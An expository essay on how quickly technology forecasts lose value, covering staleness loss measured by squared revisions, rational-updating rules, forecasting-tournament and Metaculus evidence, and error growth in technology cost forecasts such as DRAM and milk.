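# How fast technology forecasts lose value and how often to revisit them

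## What it means for a forecast to lose value

A technology forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, or what it will cost, by a given date. Governments and companies use these forecasts to set budgets, write rules and decide which risks to prepare for, and they often keep using a figure long after the people who produced it would have changed it. How often a forecast should be redone depends on how quickly it goes out of date.

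AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof, found by an AI system, that settled the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

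The 2023 forecast may still have been reasonable when it was made, despite the early proof. A 50% chance by 2050 leaves some probability for the first three years, and one early result cannot show that the researchers gave those years too little. But by the summer of 2026, the forecast had lost value for anyone still planning around 2050, because a new one would probably have given a much earlier date.

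### Horizon and age

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The forecast age is the time since somebody made the forecast or last revised it. The mathematics forecast had a horizon of 27 years and was almost three years old when the Navier–Stokes proof appeared.

Distant forecasts need not go stale faster than near ones, even though errors tend to grow with the horizon, as the record of technology costs shows. The same series of surveys asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2022, the 2016 forecast was therefore still almost as useful as a new one, whatever the true date turns out to be. Grace and colleagues then found that the date dropped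 to 2047 in 2023, so the 2016 forecast lost a good part of its value in a single year.

Short-range forecasts can also lose value quickly. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September 2026. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. About a week later, OpenAI said the model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem.

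### Three ways to lose value

The outcome can arrive early, as it did with Navier–Stokes. It happened again in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). When an outcome arrives early, the forecast loses its value all at once, sometimes before anyone notices. The 2023 survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI passed the mathematics milestone unannounced some time before the proof came out, perhaps many months earlier.

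New evidence can also change the odds while the outcome is still open. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. One mathematician in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many more problems. The mathematician also doubted that a pessimistic judgement of AI's limits, even if it was right that month, would still be right in two years. The 2023 forecast had already lost value, even though AI had not yet solved a Millennium problem.

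A forecast can also become outdated when nothing happens, because uneventful time is evidence. *Decay Functions*, a post on building an automated forecaster, describes how a probability should shrink as a deadline approaches and the event hasn't happened. The rate depends on when the event is most likely, so two forecasts with about the same horizon can age at very different speeds. If an event is equally likely at any time, a 30% chance over two years should fall to about 16% after one quiet year. A ceasefire is most fragile in its first weeks, so a 40% chance of collapse within the year may drop to 10% or lower after six calm months. Negotiators over the US debt ceiling tend to settle in the last days before the deadline, so a 70% forecast in January that they will reach a deal should still be close to 70% in November.

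Finally, a forecast can lose value because its question no longer measures what people cared about. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. AI scores on Tier 4 climbed so steeply from early 2025 that five hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities in May 2026 to write an informal "Tier 5", according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). An old forecast of the Tier 4 score could be exactly right and still give its reader little idea of how good AI has become. Researchers call this benchmark saturation, which means the best scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. A separate FrontierMath list of 49 open research problems was still far from saturated in autumn 2026, when AI alone had solved five and humans working with AI had solved another five.

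Strict wording can have the opposite effect and keep a question open after it has stopped being useful. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot qualify until a journal publishes it, and the Riemann proof may never qualify because a mathematician found it together with Claude.

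A fresh forecast would differ from the old one if the outcome has arrived early or the odds have changed. But the two can agree even when the question no longer matters. The method developed below therefore measures only part of the loss in value, and somebody has to reread the question to find the rest.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance is well calibrated if about eighty of them happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who answers "50%" to every question, on a set where half the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

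The Brier score also reflects how informative the probabilities are. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If such events happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

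Now suppose conditions change and the events happen only 60% of the time. If the forecaster keeps saying 80%, she scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 on average. If she had switched to 60%, she would have averaged 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between the two forecasts.

### Staleness loss

That last piece of arithmetic holds in general. Staleness loss is the accuracy lost by using an old forecast in place of one made today. Call the old probability q, today's probability p and the outcome x. The old forecast's Brier score exceeds today's by

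(q − x)² − (p − x)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2x).

Nobody knows x yet, but if today's forecast is well calibrated, x will equal p on average. Putting p in place of x turns the second bracket into (q − p), so

expected staleness loss = (q − p)².

For a well-calibrated forecaster, using an old probability instead of the current one increases the expected Brier loss by the expected square of the revision between them. If a forecast has moved from 30% to 50%, continuing to use 30% adds 0.04 to the expected loss. A move of 5 points adds 0.0025, a sixteenth as much, so a few large revisions can account for most of the added loss from using old forecasts.

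The formula doesn't require known outcomes, which is important for questions about 2050. Anyone with a record of successive forecasts can square the revisions and average them by forecast age to see how fast the forecasts lose value. The formula also gives a forecast's shelf life, which is the age at which staleness loss exceeds a limit set by the user. For example, a user who will tolerate a loss of 0.01 can keep a forecast until the typical revision since it was made reaches 10 percentage points.

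Using the squared revision to measure lost value assumes that today's forecast is well calibrated and has discarded no useful information from the old one. If the true chance is 35% and a forecaster jumps from 30% to 50% after a dramatic news story, her error grows from 5 points to 15. The old forecast is then better by 0.0225 − 0.0025 = 0.02 in expected squared error, whereas the squared revision would have implied that it was worse by 0.04. Even with a faultless forecaster, the squared revision gives only the average loss. If she moves from 30% to 50% for good reasons and the event doesn't happen, the old forecast has a squared error of 0.09 and the new one 0.25.

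### The two rules of rational revision

If squared revisions measure staleness, it helps to know how large they ought to be. Two rules govern this.

A forecaster's next revision should be zero on average. A forecaster at 40% who expects to be at 45% next month already believes 45% and should say so now. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. One direction can still be more likely than the other, since a 90% chance of rising by 1 point balances a 10% chance of falling by 9.

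The second rule is that the expected total of the squared revisions equals the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero once the answer is known. Their proof is short. For a single revision from p to p′,

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

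By the first rule, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero and the average squared revision must equal the average fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps extends this result to any period. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected movement over the question's whole life equals the uncertainty at the start.

The forecast that two fair coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

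A 50% forecast on a question that resolves in 12 months has a movement budget of 0.25. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 0.0208 a month. The square root of 0.0208 is 0.144, so a typical monthly move is about 14 percentage points. Many readers would consider a forecaster who moved that much indecisive. By the same arithmetic, the current forecast typically differs from the original by 25 points after three months and 35 after six. A forecast that starts at 10% has a budget of only 0.09 and a typical monthly move of about 9 points.

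The budget fixes the total movement but not its timing. If a court will decide the matter on the last day of the year and nothing relevant leaks beforehand, the forecast should stay at 50% all year, and the whole 0.25 of movement then comes in one jump. Its staleness loss is zero until that day. Setting a review interval therefore requires a record of when movement tends to happen, as well as the budget.

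Many forecasts about AI give a year instead of a probability, and years have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecaster reports an expected value, that value's expected squared movement equals the fall in the variance. A shift of 13 years, which is 169 when squared, would be startling from a forecaster whose standard deviation was 10 years (a variance of 100) but unremarkable from one whose standard deviation was 30 (a variance of 900). Without a stated spread, readers can't tell whether a revised date has moved too far.

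### Reading a record of revisions

Frequent revision is not a sign of error. The expected total of the squared changes is the same whether a forecaster publishes every day or every month. The daily changes are smaller, typically 2.6 points each in the twelve-month case.

A rational forecaster will rarely move well beyond the budget. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when such a forecaster starts from 50%, there is less than a 5% chance that the squared moves will add up to more than about 2.07, and they suspect the real threshold is nearer 1.31. They applied the rule to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair came within 5% of the rule. Squared revisions by individuals therefore probably overstate true staleness loss somewhat.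 Passing the test is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster with a mistaken picture of the world can still revise it consistently.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) criticizes US election forecasts for moving too much, including one that fell from 48% to 15% while its forecasters were stressing how uncertain the race was. The square of that one change is 44% of the total squared change expected over the whole life of a well-calibrated forecast that starts at 48%. If the race was that uncertain, the forecast should have stayed near 50% and moved little.

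Random noise in the stated numbers adds to the measured movement. Suppose a forecaster's published figure varies around her real belief with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each revision then adds an extra 0.0018 of squared movement, twice the variance of the noise. Over twelve monthly revisions this adds about 0.02, less than a tenth of the budget in the 50% case. Over 365 daily revisions it adds 0.66, more than twice the budget, although the noise barely affects the accuracy of any single forecast. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both rules to the stated beliefs of language models and works out how much this kind of noise inflates the movement.

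Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction is more suspicious than revising it often, because it looks like the predictable drift that the first rule forbids. If equal moves up and down were equally likely, six in a row in the same direction would occur about 3% of the time. Underreaction is a plausible cause. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster who accounts for only half of a major piece of news will have to revise again in the same direction to account for the rest.

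A single run of revisions in one direction is still little evidence that a forecaster made a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who wins unless he commits a gaffe before election day. If the chance of a gaffe is one half each week and three weeks remain, his chance of winning is 12.5%, and every week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Someone who looked only at that record would see three upward revisions, each bigger than the one before, and all of them correct. In seven cases out of eight, he commits a gaffe and his chance falls to zero, which offsets these rises on average.

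Deadline questions produce the same pattern in reverse. If an event that could happen at any time has a 50% chance of happening within 12 months, then in the half of cases where it doesn't happen, the forecast should fall every month. It should be 47% after the first month, 29% after six months, and zero at the end. Distinguishing this expected decline from bias requires many questions that do not share a cause. If thirty forecasts about AI all move earlier after the release of one strong model, they are much closer to one observation than to thirty.

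## Forecasting tournaments: accuracy by horizon and the value of frequent updates

Forecasting tournaments produce the data needed to measure staleness loss, because many people answer the same precisely worded questions, can update their answers at any time, and are scored when the questions resolve. The best-studied tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid rival research teams to forecast geopolitical events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

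### How the tournament worked

The project recruited volunteers through mailing lists, blogs and press coverage. They had to have a bachelor's degree or be close to finishing one, and they took psychological tests. Each of the four seasons lasted nine or ten months and had more than 100 questions, mostly about whether something would happen by a given date. The volunteers made over 400,000 predictions in all. Half of the questions were open for 81 days or less.

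The scoring rule penalized outdated forecasts. The project calculated a Brier score for every day on which a volunteer had a forecast in place, then averaged the daily scores. Forecasts stayed in place until volunteers changed them, so someone who said 70% in March and didn't return until June was scored on 70% for every day in between. The project didn't pay for accuracy. It gave a gift certificate to anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions and listed the most accurate volunteers on a leaderboard. At the end of each season, it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work in small teams.

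Forecasts improved as resolution approached. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) estimated that a forecast on a question's closing day scored about 0.73 standard deviations better than one on its opening day, after allowing for differences between forecasters. For a question of median length, that is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation a month. Because early and late forecasts address the same question, the gap is close to a direct measure of how much accuracy is lost when a forecast goes stale. It may overstate that loss somewhat, because the volunteers chose when to return to a question and probably did so when there was news.

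The tournament's questions had horizons too short to show much about accuracy over several years. An extrapolation in *How feasible is long range forecasting* is at least compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy "fairly slowly" at longer horizons, but it extends well beyond the data.

### Who revised often, and by how much

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 volunteers who had each revised a forecast on at least ten questions. They measured how many forecasts each person made per question, how much they changed their forecast each time, and how often they re-entered the same number. They then split each person's questions at random into two halves, used the person's habits on one half to predict their accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. This guards against mistaking luck on a few questions for the benefit of a habit.

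The average volunteer made only two forecasts per question, an initial one and one revision. A typical revision changed the forecast by 20 percentage points. Volunteers were very consistent in how often they revised. The correlation between revision frequency on one half of a person's questions and on the other half was 0.98, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

The Brier scores here are halved from the tournament's 0-to-2 range to the usual 0-to-1 scale, on which lower is better. An untrained volunteer with average habits scored 0.18. A similar person who made 2.8 forecasts per question would score about 0.165, and one who made 1.1 would score 0.195. The predicted difference was just as large for the size of updates, with a score of 0.165 for someone who moved 10 percentage points at a time and 0.195 for someone who moved 31. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse scores.

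Dividing the volunteers at the median of each habit, which was 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 points per revision, gives four groups.

| Revisions | Volunteers | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.216 |

The gap between the best and worst groups is 0.07. The staleness formula gives the same expected loss for using a probability 26 points out of date.

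Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time. On a question of typical length, they made a new forecast every two or three weeks. Among these 175 people, the link between update frequency and accuracy was about a third weaker, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The sample is small, but diminishing returns are plausible, since someone who looked at a question two weeks ago has little to catch up on.

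### Does revising often make people more accurate?

Diligence may explain why people who revise often forecast more accurately. In the tournament, they also logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Nobody randomly assigned volunteers to revise every week or every month, so the tournament cannot show directly whether revising more often improves accuracy.

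The timing of frequent revisers' advantage suggests that revising helped. Their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but by the last forecast they were well ahead, and forecasters who revised one standard deviation more often were 0.18 standard deviations more accurate. If frequency were only a sign of general ability, the advantage should have been there from the start. Part of the lead arose because their last forecasts came later, when the answer was easier to see, but that is an expected benefit of replacing an old forecast. It is unclear how much the volunteers gained from revising itself and how much from the reading they did beforehand. Re-entering a forecast without checking the news would presumably not improve accuracy.

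Volunteers who changed their forecasts in small steps had made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller and larger steps. Shrinking the steps made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% better. Telling people to move in small steps would therefore have made their forecasts worse.

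That result means the volunteers slightly underreacted to news. Yet their forecasts also moved too much on average, by Augenblick and Rabin's test. Both can be true if many first forecasts were too extreme. A volunteer who starts at 10% when the evidence supports 40% has a movement budget of 0.09, and correcting the mistake in one step uses all of it. The excess movement was large among people who made big revisions and close to zero among those who made small ones. It was also greater among people who revised rarely than among those who revised often.

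The project came closest to testing frequent revision experimentally when it gave a randomly chosen half of the volunteers about an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and revising in response to news. The trained volunteers were 8 to 10% more accurate than the others, revised about 15% more often (a difference that could be chance) and made revisions that were 12% smaller. The researchers attributed 17% of the training's benefit to more frequent revision, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 35%. The estimate also assumes that revising more often improved accuracy, which the project couldn't confirm because it randomized only the training. Learning about base rates could have made people more accurate and also led them to revise more often, without the extra revisions improving their accuracy.

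On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions on any subject, users who revised their predictions did no better overall. This is a small piece of evidence against the value of frequent updates, but it is weak evidence about people in general because three users made half of the site's 9,230 revisions.

Revising a forecast probably improves accuracy when the forecaster has learned something since last time. The case is strongest for forecasting a question several times instead of once, and much weaker for updating every few days instead of every few weeks.

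### How crowd forecasts discount old opinions

A crowd forecast combines numbers that people entered on different days, so part of it is always out of date. The Good Judgment Project therefore gave more weight to recent forecasts, and also to people with good records. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, describe two common ways to discount older forecasts. One keeps only the most recent 20%, and the other reduces each forecast's weight exponentially as it ages.

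The exponential rule follows from assuming a fixed chance, p, that some event between one forecast and the next makes all earlier forecasts obsolete. A forecast followed by k newer ones is then still valid with probability (1 − p)^k, which is the weight it should get. If p is 5%, the weight halves after 13 or 14 newer forecasts.

Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", which is the median of its users' forecasts weighted by recency. The site has used a formula that ranks each person's latest forecast from the oldest, 1, to the newest, N, and gives the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. A recent forecast loses about 1/(2√N) of its weight each time another person makes a newer one. With 100 forecasters this is 5%, the same as in the example above. With 1,000 forecasters it is 1.6%, and a new forecast loses half its weight only after about 43 other people have made newer ones.

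The half-life is therefore measured in forecasts, not days. On a question with 100 forecasters, a forecast loses half its weight in about a week if two people a day overtake it with newer forecasts, and in more than six months if two people a month do. This works well if people return when there is news, but on a neglected question, forecasts can keep most of their weight long after the situation has changed.

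Hassoun and colleagues try to detect when opinion shifted. Their method starts with exponential discounting, then calculates, for every point in a question's history, the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It gives less weight to all forecasts made before a probable break. In one example, a question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, the method found a probable break in early August 2017. It gave forecasts made after the break weights of 0.8 or more and those made before it weights of less than 0.25, although some were only days apart. Across 650 Metaculus questions, the method outperformed the standard ones.

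### The complaint that Metaculus is slow

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. If a share price did that, he argued, investors would notice and the pattern would stop. He suspected that the decline came from the way the site combines forecasts. If most people had said 80% and a couple of newcomers a day said 10%, the average would fall slowly even though everyone paying attention already believed 10%.

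A weighted median can respond to new forecasts more abruptly than an average. Suppose 100 people have forecast 80%, and after dramatic news two of them a day change their forecasts to 10%. Under the formula above, the newest 12 forecasts hold just under half of the total weight, so the community prediction would stay at 80% for six days and drop to 10% on the seventh. Real opinions are more varied, so the fall would be more gradual.

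*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests the complaint on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the community prediction lagged behind the news, a rise one day would make another rise more likely the next. Instead, forecasts that had risen generally tended to fall back, as they would if random noise had pushed them up. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed momentum, with a day-to-day correlation of perhaps 0.1 that disappeared over two days. The steady fall that bothered Alexander may have been the normal decline in a forecast when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened.

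The correlation across 1,000 questions is good evidence against the claim that Metaculus is always slow, but weaker evidence about the days after a big surprise. Surprises are rare, so everyday noise dominates the correlation. It also wouldn't detect a median that stayed still for six days after the news and then jumped, because that pattern creates no momentum from one day to the next. Just after major news, the newest individual forecasts may be a better guide than the community prediction.

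### Why distant forecasts can look more accurate

Forecasts on PredictionBook seem to get more accurate as the horizon grows, the opposite of what one would expect. Those with a horizon of less than a year have an average Brier score of 0.162 (lower is better), while those with a horizon of more than five years average 0.140. The long-range group is much smaller, at about 1,400 forecasts against 36,000, but not tiny. Community predictions on Metaculus follow the expected pattern, with scores of 0.151 for horizons under a year and nearly 0.17 for longer ones. Even there, knowing how long a question stays open is almost no help in predicting how well people will forecast it.

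The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. Many long-range questions ask whether something dramatic will happen, and the answer is usually no. Short-range questions are more often about close contests. This difference can reverse the result, as an invented example shows.

| Questions | Forecasts made 3 years ahead | Forecasts made 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|
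| Hard | 0.24 (10 forecasts) | 0.18 (90 forecasts) |
| Easy | 0.10 (90 forecasts) | 0.04 (10 forecasts) |
| All | 0.114 | 0.166 |

The early forecasts are worse by 0.06 on both hard and easy questions. In the bottom row they look better by about 0.05, as if forecasts improved with age, because most of the early forecasts are on easy questions. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The 0.06 is the relevant figure for someone deciding when to redo a forecast, because they already have a particular question in mind.

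Subtracting each question's average score from the scores of its individual forecasts applies the same adjustment to real data. After this adjustment, forecasts made further from resolution do worse on both sites. The relationship is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance.

The data don't show precisely when forecasts become no better than always predicting 50%. Fitting one type of curve to the pooled forecasts suggests that this happens after 3.6 years on Metaculus and 18 years on PredictionBook. Another type of curve, which fits almost as well, gives 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook.

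Comparisons of how much forecasts move have the same problem. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports lower accuracy on questions where the forecast moved more, but this does not mean that revising forecasts makes them less accurate. A question that starts near 50% is expected to move more and score worse than one that starts near 0% or 100%, whatever the forecasters do.

Horizon does seem to affect how much people overestimate the chance of an event. On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap widened at longer horizons. A correction fitted to PredictionBook forecasts with horizons over five years turns a stated 50% into about 32%. People may find it hard to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. Applying this correction to AI would be risky, because some major AI results have arrived much earlier than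 forecasters expected.

### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus examined its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI that had resolved by 2023. The community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Both scores are much worse than the site's results on all subjects, which *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* puts at 0.127 and 0.122.

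Critics had called the AI record close to chance, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The company replied that even perfectly calibrated forecasts score badly when outcomes are truly uncertain. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time through bad luck alone. The AI questions may have been harder than average, but 64 questions are too few to tell. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the community prediction's error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the allowed range.

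These scores are averages over the whole time each question was open, so they give some idea of how good the forecasts were but not of how fast they lost value.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence on horizons of a decade or more is scarce, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses. But *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports results for numerical forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

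The table compares their average Brier scores with the scores from always predicting the true frequency of change. This benchmark is demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: true frequency | Borders: forecasters | Borders: true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
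| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasters' error grew with the horizon, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of that growth has nothing to do with skill, because very little changes in five years and a near-zero probability of change is almost always right. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases did change. But on borders, the forecasters' lead over the benchmark also shrank, from about a third at five years to roughly a tenth at 25.

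Specialists kept a clear advantage on nuclear weapons. At the 25-year horizon, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. They did no better than non-specialists on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also found that most forecasters raised their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. If the risk per year is constant, a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. When forecasters started at 10% or more, their estimates for longer periods were usually lower than a constant rate implies.

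The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly, and they attribute much of the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. The study also measures how accuracy varies with a forecast's horizon, not its age. Each person gave all three estimates on the same day and nobody revised them in 2005, so the results cannot show how much revision would have improved accuracy.

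### From politics to technology

Political forecasting tournaments are a doubtful guide to how quickly technology forecasts go out of date. In the Good Judgment Project, 77% of the questions that had a status quo ended with it unchanged. Much of the updating that such questions need is for time passing without the event, which requires little more than knowing the date. Forecasts about a fast-moving technology also go out of date because of new developments, which forecasters have to find and interpret.

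News about technology may also come in larger pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where big shifts are common, such as in clinical trials, which publish data in a few highly informative steps. The release of a new AI model is similar. A forecaster who checks every two weeks may find nothing to change for months and then need to make a large revision in a day, so frequent small revisions would not be a sign of skill on such a question.

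People also don't necessarily revise their forecasts when they have time and arguments to consider. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters debated long-run threats, including AI, for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Small revisions on such questions could mean that little has changed, or that nothing observable has yet forced anyone to reconsider. Technologies with many years of annual measurements avoid this difficulty because anyone can compare an old forecast with the figures that followed.

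## Technology cost forecasts and the growth of error over time

Few old technology forecasts are precise enough to show how error grows. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reported that he could learn little from the track record of predictions made at least ten years ahead. He found only a few studies that scored large collections of such forecasts, and when he commissioned a follow-up to one of them, its results were also hard to interpret.

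Vague wording made some forecasts hard to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to arrive between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. It could be right or wrong by decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Forecasters in 1980 expected 400 cities to have more than a million people in 2000, but the follow-up study found no exact figures for that year.

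Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely stated probabilities, which makes it impossible to check their calibration. Forecasts seldom came with a simple baseline, such as a continuation of the existing trend, to show whether the questions were difficult. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies had ever scored them.

His search left out studies confined to subjects with long runs of data, such as technology costs. Researchers who study these costs don't need to find old forecasts. They can apply a fixed method to the data that existed in 1970 or 1990 and compare the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

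### A random walk with a trend

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with cost and price records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals, beer and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years.

Their model is a generalized Moore's law, in which a technology's cost tends to fall by the same percentage every year. Writing y for the natural logarithm of the cost, the model is

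next year's y = this year's y + μ + a random shock.

The trend, μ, is the average yearly change. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility. A trend of −0.02 means the cost falls about 2% a year, and a trend of −0.45 means it falls 36% a year.

Shocks in this random walk model are permanent. If a shortage pushes the cost 10% above its expected path this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. The older practice was to draw a straight line through all the data and expect the cost to return to it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

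Each forecast started from the latest cost and continued the average yearly change of the previous five years. Repeating this from every possible starting year in each record, for every later year up to 20 years ahead, produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

### How error grows with the horizon

If the model is right, the variance of the forecast error at a horizon of τ years is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

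The K²τ term comes from future shocks: each year adds an independent shock with variance K², and these variances add up over τ years. A longer history doesn't reduce this term, because the shocks haven't happened yet.

The K²τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats this error every year, so after τ years the total error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

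Trend error eventually dominates because it grows with the square of the horizon, while the contribution of the shocks grows in proportion to the horizon. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the history used to estimate the trend. With five years of history, the shocks contribute 1 unit of K² at a one-year horizon and the trend contributes 0.2. At five years each contributes 5, and at 20 years the shocks contribute 20 and the trend 80. With 20 years of history, the trend would contribute 20 instead of 80 at the 20-year horizon. When the data cover only a few years, as with the length of tasks that AI models can complete, trend error becomes the larger source of error within a few years.

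The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlation between years, since an unusually large fall in cost tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. However, they chose the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, and a weaker correlation, estimated directly from the cost records, failed their tests. The evidence is therefore better for how errors grow with the horizon than for how large they are.

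The test was also slightly easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record, including the years they then forecast, to decide whether it was improving. Someone in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling. For example, they excluded nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

Forecasts based on longer histories, up to 16 years, had smaller errors, by about as much as the formula implies. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable and that forecasters lose accuracy when they use only the latest few years.

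### Memory chips and milk

DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and American milk are near the two extremes of the data. DRAM had a trend of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38, while milk had −0.02 and 0.02. The table shows the ranges the simple formula gives for a product that costs $100 today, with the trend estimated from ten yearly changes. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within each range.

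| Years ahead | DRAM: central forecast | DRAM: range | Milk: central forecast | Milk: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $43 to $95 | $98 | $96 to $100 |
| 5 | $11 | $3.70 to $30 | $90 | $86 to $96 |
| 10 | $1.10 | $0.20 to $6.10 | $82 | $75 to $90 |

After ten years, a cost forecast is typically off by a factor of 5.5 for DRAM and by 9% for milk, so a ten-year DRAM forecast that misses by a factor of five is not evidence of a bad forecaster. Forecasts of the direction of change are about equally reliable for both products, because the expected fall is 2.6 times the typical error for DRAM and 2.2 times for milk.

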